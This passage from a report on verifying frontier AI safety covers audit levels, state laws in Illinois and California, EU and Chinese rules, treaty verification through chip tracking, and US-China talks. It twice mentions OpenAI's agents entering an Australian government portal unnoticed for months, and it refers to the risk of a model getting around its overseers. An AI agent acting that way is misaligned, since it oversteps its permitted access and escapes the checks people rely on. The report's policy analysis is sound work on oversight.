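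| 4: very high | Tamper-evident records from all the hardware, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At level 1, auditors take most of the company's statements on trust. From level 2, they begin to turn the developer's internal findings into evidence that others can use, by repeating a sample of its tests. Suppose a developer reports 40 test results, of which four are false, and the auditor repeats eight chosen at random. The chance that at least one of the false results is among them is

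1 − (32 × 31 × 30 × 29)/(40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 61%.

Repeating 16 of the tests raises the chance to 88%. A level-2 auditor would also compare statistical "signatures" of the audited and deployed models to check that the two models are the same, which addresses the problem of identity.

Auditors cannot establish completeness until level 3, which requires a reliable account of all the company's compute. At level 4, they would also destroy samples of the hardware to look for tampering and offer rewards to employees who reveal unrecorded computing. Brundage and colleagues call level 4 "treaty-grade" and think it might one day help the United States and China verify shared safety standards.

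In January 2026, they judged level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought levels 3 and 4 might be ready in 2027 if large investments began soon, but called both dates uncertain. They advised using level 1 for frontier AI in general and making level 2 the near-term goal for the leading developers. Even a level 2 audit could miss a secret training run.

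#### Auditing the company as well as the model

An audit can be correct about one model and still mislead people about the company that made it. A developer may have a well-controlled public chatbot and an internal research model with fewer filters and wider permissions. It may protect its public service well but its stored weights badly, so that a thief could run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its hardware and how it makes decisions.

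An audit can also go out of date within days, because a developer may change a filter or give a model a new tool. One proposal is for a certificate to lapse after an important change, though there is no agreement yet on how large the change would have to be. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

### Evaluators inside the company

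Evaluators who work inside a company are more likely to notice a project that nobody mentioned than an auditor who visits once a year and depends on being told what to look at. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and OpenAI pledged to do so.

Anthropic had asked for less in June, when its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that every frontier developer engage at least one qualified evaluator to publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. In an essay that month, Amodei called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he also wanted a government agency to be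 able to block or withdraw dangerous models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration requires aircraft to pass inspection.

METR's team at Anthropic, described earlier, is the most developed example so far. Its continuing presence and access to internal systems resemble level 3 on the scale proposed by Brundage and colleagues, but the team has less authority than a level-3 auditor. For instance, it cannot see the architecture of Anthropic's models, and no oversight body has a right to its unredacted findings.

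This arrangement and OpenAI's apparently weaker one are also voluntary. Either company may give less access when the findings are embarrassing or a rival is catching up. If a law required the access, a developer could not withdraw it when outsiders most needed it.

### What the rules require

#### Illinois

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. California and New York already required developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, but the law firm Akerman points out that neither state had a clear way to verify that developers followed their plans.

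The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual gross revenues above $500 million, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Each must publish a safety framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. Under the text from the Illinois General Assembly, the framework must also cover models that a company uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets around the people or programs overseeing it. This matters because the agents that caused trouble in 2026 were often doing internal work.

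From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying, a developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the framework requirements, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The auditor must have suitable experience and receives access to all necessary materials, but must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules (DLA Piper, 2026). Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that legislators clarified the auditors' qualifications and the protection of proprietary information after Anthropic and others raised concerns.

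For most of these companies, the cost should be small. A $1 million audit would take 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest developer covered. The penalties are also small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to a summary by the software reseller Carahsoft. If a developer gained $10 million by skipping a safeguard and kept the money, it would still be $9 million ahead after a $1 million fine, so the fine alone would not deter it even if it was certain to be caught. Damage to its reputation might hurt it much more than the fine, but only if the public learns of the violation. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act.

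#### California

California has so far concentrated on creating a supply of competent auditors. SB 813, one of two laws Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states expressly that no developer has to hire one. Developers may still find an audit worthwhile, because a court hearing a claim for harm can treat it as relevant but not conclusive evidence. Fathom also has an interest here, since the Office of Senate Floor Analyses lists it as the source of the bill in *SB 813* (2026).

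The other law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may audit the controls that companies need to comply with state law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee, which analysed an earlier version, said the aim was to have reliable auditors available if a later law made audits compulsory. Industry associations opposed the bill.

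Legislators weakened one of the safeguards in AB 1405 before it was signed. The versions collected in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that an earlier draft made auditors wait 12 months before taking a job with a company they had audited. The signed version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, and a more general rule covers conflicts of interest. Auditors are therefore freer to join a company soon after auditing it than they would have been under the earlier draft.

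Other American governments are considering similar systems. DLA Piper describes a draft federal bill that would require large developers to hire verification organisations, which the government would license and oversee. Virginia has ordered a study of whether such a system would work there.

#### The White House Accord

The White House Accord also provides for audits, but a company that refused one would be breaking a public promise, not a law. The Accord may still help a company's safety staff, who can now point to their employer's signature when they ask for an outside check.

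#### The European Union and China

The European Union gives more of the work to a public authority. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Articles 91 and 92 let it demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model and its source code if required. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, a far stronger deterrent than the penalties in Illinois. The Commission also doesn't depend on the developer for fees, but it needs enough skilled people to use these powers.

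China requires some checks at an earlier stage. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply only to services offered to the public, so they leave out purely internal use, unlike the Illinois framework requirement. Under Article 17, a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people has to carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Article 19 lets officials inspect a service and obliges the company to explain its training data and how its algorithm works. The measures also require content to uphold "core socialist values". A model can meet the Chinese specification and still be dangerous in ways unrelated to politics, and inspections cannot solve this because it is a problem of validation.

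### Whether the auditors can be trusted

#### Payment

In Illinois, the developer hires its own auditor. California's SB 813 lets a verification organisation accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, as long as the fees do not depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues consider such a condition necessary but insufficient, because an auditor who wants to be hired again may still hesitate to report bad news.

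In other fields, a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees counts as a threat to the auditor's independence. To stay within a 10% limit, an auditor whose clients all pay the same would need at least ten of them. There may not be ten frontier developers willing to hire the same firm, in which case the firm would need other business or a looser limit.

A two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence that how auditors are paid matters. Under the old system, factories hired their own pollution auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.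 The experiment does not show how much each change contributed, and pollution is far easier to measure than the safety of an AI model. But a state could copy the central pool without waiting for better ways to test models. Brundage and colleagues want progress towards alternative ways of paying AI auditors by the end of 2026, before the present system becomes established.

#### Expertise

Few people understand both frontier AI and auditing, and many of those who know most about frontier AI own shares in the companies that develop it. If auditing firms exclude them all, too few experts may be left. Brundage and colleagues suggest barring lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, while letting other experts do narrow technical work if they disclose their holdings. Lead auditors could also hire specialists for subjects such as biology. These are sensible compromises, though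 a lead auditor may struggle to overrule a specialist whose work nobody else on the team understands.

The first compulsory audits in Illinois are due about a year and a half after the signing of the act. Few auditors will have done an audit above level 1 by then, unless voluntary audits grow quickly. A few firms might then audit nearly every developer, so one firm's mistaken method could affect the whole industry.

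#### Leaks

An auditor with access to weights and training methods could steal or lose them. If several developers share an auditor, secrets might also pass from one developer to another. Companies in other industries can reduce similar risks during a merger by using "clean teams", which examine a company's secrets but stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. AI auditors could work on the developer's premises with monitored computers, and different auditors could see different parts of the system.

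The auditor's tests also have to stay secret, so Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments that the developer cannot access. The Illinois rule that auditors must follow the developer's security procedures protects only the developer, which could make those procedures slow enough to obstruct an audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend independent mediation for disputes over access, which would make this harder.

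#### Audits of paperwork

A developer with dangerous models could pass an audit because its documents are in order. The Illinois audit checks whether a company has complied with requirements about a framework that the company wrote, so a developer that promises less may pass more easily. California narrowed SB 813 in a similar way. An earlier version, as described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, allowed an audit to verify whether an AI system or model itself complied with state law. The signed version defines an audit as an assessment of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs in order to comply.

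The law firm Cooley (2026) takes a more favourable view of the Illinois act, which requires companies to describe their processes and demonstrate that they work as intended. The second requirement can matter a great deal. For example, in the months before OpenAI discovered that its agents had entered an Australian government portal, an auditor could have asked who was responsible for reading the agents' logs, picked a week at random, and checked whether anybody had read them. These checks don't require a way to measure whether a model is harmless.

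Audits of this kind can therefore catch neglect, which seems to have been a large part of the problem in 2026. They are much less useful when a company follows procedures that rely on a poor test. If a framework allows the release of any model that stays within the limit in the biology graduates' trial, an auditor can confirm the score and the decision that followed, but not that the trial was the right test.

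## Verification between states

If the attorney general of Illinois thinks a developer has broken the state's AI law, a court can settle the matter and fine the developer. A government that suspects another government of breaking a treaty has no such court. Some treaties let it complain to the United Nations Security Council, but any of the council's five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto a decision there.

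Inspectors can enter a country only with its consent, so negotiators have to agree beforehand on what inspectors may see. The host government runs the police and the courts, which can make it dangerous for staff to talk to inspectors. Other states have to impose any penalty, usually through sanctions or by resuming whatever the treaty made them give up. A state can also leave the treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

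### What verification does for a treaty

Treaty verification has three purposes: to detect violations, to deter states from attempting them, and to build confidence among states that comply.

Detecting a violation is useful only if other states still have time to respond. A state could turn separated plutonium into bomb parts within weeks, so the International Atomic Energy Agency plans its inspections to detect the loss of 8 kilograms, roughly enough for one bomb, within about a month. If equally accurate inspections took place only every two years, the state could finish the bomb first. Late detection is also a weaker deterrent, because a state has little to fear from inspectors who will discover its project only after it has succeeded.

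Confidence that the other side is complying matters most to states that intend to comply themselves. Without it, a government may break an agreement because it wrongly believes the other side already has. Good evidence of compliance also helps a government answer its own generals when they ask why it is holding back.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors and no verification protocol. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly built up a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, and no outsider had the right to inspect the site. Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992. Negotiators later spent years on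 a protocol that would have provided for declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats while exposing commercial and defence secrets.

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention first settled how compliance would be verified. The Soviet Union removed a major obstacle in 1987 by accepting on-site inspections, and governments tried out inspections at chemical plants before the treaty opened for signature in 1993. Members must declare their stocks and destroy them while inspectors from a permanent organisation watch. The United States destroyed the last declared stock in 2023. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that inspectors may also interview staff, and that any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member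 has ever demanded a short-notice inspection under this rule.

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention found an acceptable but imperfect system of verification. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Investigators later concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons again in 2017, and for the rest of Bashar al-Assad's rule inspectors could not confirm that Syria's declaration was complete.

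Much of the difference between the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention comes from how the weapons are made. A militarily useful stock of nerve agent requires tonnes of particular ingredients and a plant to process them, whereas a small culture of bacteria can grow into a large one in equipment that also makes vaccines. Training a very large AI model is more like making nerve agent, because it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, but inventing a better training method can be more like growing bacteria.

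### What states could check now and in five years

Harack and colleagues sort possible AI agreements into five families, then judge whether states could verify examples of each. They assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover even that work.

| Family | Example | If states began today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|---|
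| Transfer knowledge | Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources | Working towards an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting and responding to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate | Rules on computations in data centres | No | Yes |
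| Regulate | Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Pooling resources is the easiest arrangement to verify because a joint institution normally shows its members what it does with their contributions. In the 1950s, the European Coal and Steel Community pooled two industries that countries need to fight wars. When one state gives another chips or knowledge, verification becomes difficult after the transfer because the sender cannot easily tell what the recipient will do with them.

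Rules on data centres become verifiable only if states install special hardware and build a data centre that both sides trust. The five years start when that work starts, so any delay moves the date back. Harack and colleagues expect much less progress on weapons, because of technical limits and political sensitivity. A drone can be anywhere, its design is secret, and its owner can change the software the day after an inspection.

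### Chips that nobody declared

Baker and colleagues focus on projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. They describe six layers of verification that should each provide largely independent evidence. Three layers use equipment: security features inside the chips, network taps, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

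Several weak layers can add up to a strong system. If each had a 30% chance of exposing a violation, and their failures were independent, the six together would expose it with probability

1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 88%.

In practice, some layers of verification would fail together. A government that frightens its staff into silence weakens both whistleblower programmes and interviews. These two layers are also among those that states could set up soonest, since they need little new technology.

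Scher and Thiergart start with finding the chips. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Later, chips could report their own position by answering signals from servers around the world. A signal travels at most 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. This check fails if somebody has copied the chip's secret key to another machine. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often replace missing technology. This requires the host to let foreigners into its data centres.

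The three studies agree on a good deal. All concentrate on chips, all think that states could eventually verify limits on large-scale AI, and all say that much of the necessary equipment still needs years of work. They differ mainly over undeclared data centres:

- Harack and colleagues would use satellites and intelligence to learn the broad outline of a country's computing and electricity supply.
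- Baker and colleagues make the search for hidden sites a separate goal and would apply several of their layers to it.
- Scher and Thiergart would follow chips from the factory instead of hunting for buildings. They expect secret data centres to be hard to detect and small sites to become able to train a model together, while only a few companies make advanced chips.

Tracking chips seems the most promising method, but the count has to be very accurate. Suppose factories have shipped 5 million chips and inspectors find 98% of them. The missing 2% is 100,000 chips. Baker and colleagues want states to be able to check projects that use thousands of chips each, and the missing chips could supply many projects of that size. Chips that changed hands before anyone started counting would be the hardest to trace.

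The method also works best when few countries make or own chips. Scher and Thiergart note that export controls help by reducing the number of governments whose cooperation is essential. But controls also encourage the excluded country to make its own chips. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of the NVIDIA chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to develop its own. He thought China was probably many years behind. But as China's chip production grows, a reliable count will depend more on access to its factories.

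### Why treaties would limit inputs

Most proposals address the danger of AI models by limiting chips and training runs, because a treaty can only use properties that both sides know how to measure. Scher and Thiergart say that an ideal agreement might let developers proceed once an international body had approved their safety case. They use limits on training compute instead because the science of AI safety is too undeveloped to support such a rule. If American and Chinese experts could not agree on which test results show that a model is safe, each government could accuse the other of a violation without being able to prove it.

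Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) have drafted a treaty along these lines. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training, verify the limits by tracking chips, and ban dangerous research. People could keep using today's AI applications.

Arms control shows the risk in limits of this kind. The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers, which satellites could count, but not the number of warheads, which were hidden inside the missiles. Both countries then enlarged their arsenals enormously within the agreement by fitting several warheads to each missile.

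Better algorithms could make a limit on compute less effective. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, a developer that stayed below a limit of 10²⁶ calculations could, after three years, build a model that would originally have needed 8 × 10²⁶. Negotiators could keep lowering the limit, but it would then affect smaller and smaller projects, which are harder to find.

An intermediate kind of rule, of which Baker and colleagues give an example, would require developers to run specified tests of whether a model can help with weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any serious risk before deploying the model widely. An inspector can confirm that a developer ran the tests and what the scores were. The treaty would still depend on the quality of its tests, but the parties could improve them without renegotiating the rest.

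### Banning research

If better algorithms can undermine a limit on compute, an agreement to halt AI progress may have to restrict research as well. Such a restriction is probably the hardest thing anyone has proposed to verify. Scher asks how governments could verify it but leaves open which research they should ban.

The main problem is that AI research can be done at a small scale. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100s, a widely used NVIDIA AI chip, or with about 10²¹ calculations in total. That is a hundred-thousandth of the 10²⁶ threshold in President Biden's executive order. At 10¹⁵ calculations a second per chip, eight chips could finish the work in 35 hours. Scher calls clusters of this size "effectively undetectable" because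 he knows of no method that could reliably find them all.

Some facts make verification easier. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so a serious project eventually needs enough chips to attract attention. Scher also estimates that only tens of thousands of people have relevant skills, few enough for governments to track many of them. He expects a legal ban to cut total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because law-abiding companies would stop and investors would leave, although he calls this figure speculative.

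AI systems may soon do much of the research themselves, which could make verification harder or easier. An AI researcher is trivial to copy, and smaller models can run on ordinary computers, so the research could be harder to detect. But inspectors can read everything an AI system writes, while people would object to being monitored that closely.

Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms: eight for finding covert projects, twelve for watching organisations that have declared themselves, five for checking how they use chips, and three for preventing the spread of AI systems and methods. Several have working precedents. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. American regulators have kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher suggests similar resident auditors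 for AI laboratories, along with AI programs that read all the research code and report only suspected violations.

Other mechanisms would be much more intrusive, such as monitoring software on researchers' computers, sting operations and lie detectors. Screening every researcher could also lead to many false accusations. If 30 of 30,000 researchers worked on a secret project, a lie detector that caught 80% of them but wrongly accused 10% of the innocent would flag 24 guilty people and 2,997 innocent ones, so more than 99% of the accusations would be false. Scher thinks even unreliable signals could prompt further investigation, but he also says some of his 28 mechanisms may prove undesirable.

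### How long a pause could last

A pause that states can verify at the start may still become harder to sustain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) extends Gan's model of racing laboratories to two countries that both stop improving their AI systems but continue safety research. The follower is six months behind the leader. Either country can secretly resume improving its systems, and the other then has a limited time to find out and respond, which Gan calls the response window.

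Gan measures capability on a scale from 0, where the race in his earlier model begins, to 1, where it ends. The follower starts about 0.058 behind the leader. If it cheats at the beginning of the pause, it initially gains about 0.0062 a month by absorbing the leader's ideas and 0.0014 from its own research. It has less to absorb as the gap narrows, so catching up takes 12 months.

Both countries keep installing chips during the pause. In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. If the follower complies for two years and then cheats, the gap is still 0.058, but its own research now starts out adding about 0.0056 a month. It catches up in 5.74 months.

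The less time a country has to respond to cheating, the more monitoring is needed to deter it. But neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement. In the example, the monitoring needed reaches the most the countries will pay for in month 18.9, when the response window has shrunk to 6.89 months. The table shows how other assumptions change this date.

| Assumption | Last month in which cooperation can be supported |
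|---|---|
| Original example | 18.9 |
| Verified, matched safety research in both countries | 25.5 |
| Monitoring at half the cost | 31.8 |
| Monitoring at twice the cost | None |

All these dates fall well short of the five years that the United States and China would pause under Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project.

Month 18.9 is not a forecast, because it depends on assumed inputs. Gan took the follower's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project. He himself chose the growth of compute, the value of an agreement to each country and the resources that monitoring uses. He left out the secrets that monitoring may expose and kept the leader's own opportunity to cheat constant. If that opportunity also shrank, cooperation could fail sooner. Even when cooperation is possible in the model, both countries may still race because each expects the other to.

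The general mechanism is more convincing than the dates. If chips accumulate during a pause, cheating gets faster every month. In this model, a treaty that also froze each country's stock of chips would keep the follower's catch-up time at 12 months, but inspectors would have to monitor chip production as well as data centres. Gan also finds that near-equal countries have more trouble trusting each other. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

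### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk about AI risks, but not to verify anything. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping made an AI safety discussion one of the main results of their summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In September they established a regular dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical, but the American one calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term.

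In a speech in New York on 10 November about the next round of talks, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, and warned against illusions about their differences, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. A week later the incident channel was still not working. Officials had mostly been contacting each other directly, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

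A safety channel between governments is useful when both sides want to prevent the same accident. It doesn't verify compliance, because each government decides what to report and can report only what it knows. Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, see this limited knowledge as the more urgent problem. They point out that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents. The main federal agency for testing AI has a budget of only $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China has more rules, but it divides oversight among several ministries and has no central body of specialists. OpenAI took between one and three months to discover that its agents had entered an Australian government portal. If the portal had been Chinese, a hotline would not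 have helped until OpenAI discovered the intrusion.

#### A promise to keep humans in charge

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. A similar understanding from November 2024 already covered AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said more broadly that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control.

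The November agreement would be extremely hard to verify. No written statement from the meeting included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. They have yet to define a "major" operation or say how much human involvement is enough. An officer who has three seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved in the decision, but may have little influence on it. Even with a precise definition, the rule would be among those that Harack and colleagues consider hardest to verify, because an inspector would need access to military command systems. The promise may still be worthwhile if both governments want to keep it for their own reasons.

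The next official dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Three days earlier, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how to turn the aims of AI governance into concrete claims that somebody can check. They describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and consider how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust. They acknowledge that the methods are at different stages, and that practical arrangements will need more research, testing and work with governments and industry. The paper commits neither government to anything, but joint technical work can start before governments agree on any limits.

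### The case against

Many people doubt that verification between the United States and China will get much further. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit's modest results may be close to the most that current relations allow. He says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which gives it a reason to avoid limits. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Lee and Hedlin also expect binding, verifiable agreements to take a long time.

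Some officials would rather rely on America's technological lead, which Bessent describes as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Scher and Thiergart accept that strong export controls and very good protection of model weights might make an international agreement unnecessary, at least for a while. The American government could then regulate the leading developers by itself. In Gan's example, however, a leader that pauses alone has only 12 months before the follower catches up, so a lead allows only a short delay.

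AI agreements may also need better verification than past arms control did. The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, by the treaty's counting rules, so ten hidden warheads would have changed little. If a single advanced AI system could give its owner a decisive advantage, one hidden project would be enough to defeat the agreement. A 90% chance of detecting it might then be too low, particularly if the discovery came late.

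This is a serious objection to a treaty on which a country's survival would depend, but a weaker one to more limited agreements. A secret project would have to work with fewer chips and people than an open one, and its government would have to keep every participant quiet. Without an agreement, both sides would continue to develop the same systems unchecked. Whether imperfect verification is worth having therefore depends on how decisive a hidden lead would be, which nobody knows.

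Verification can also cause harm. A government that trusts a weak system may relax while its rival cheats, as the Soviet Union cheated under the Biological Weapons Convention. Inspectors may also expose an honest state's weaknesses. Baker and colleagues warn that a verification system without proper limits could leak sensitive information, slow innovation and concentrate power among those who run it. Equipment that checks what a chip is doing might also let other states switch it off. A government that accepted such equipment in its hospitals, banks and power stations would give those states a means of coercion, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.
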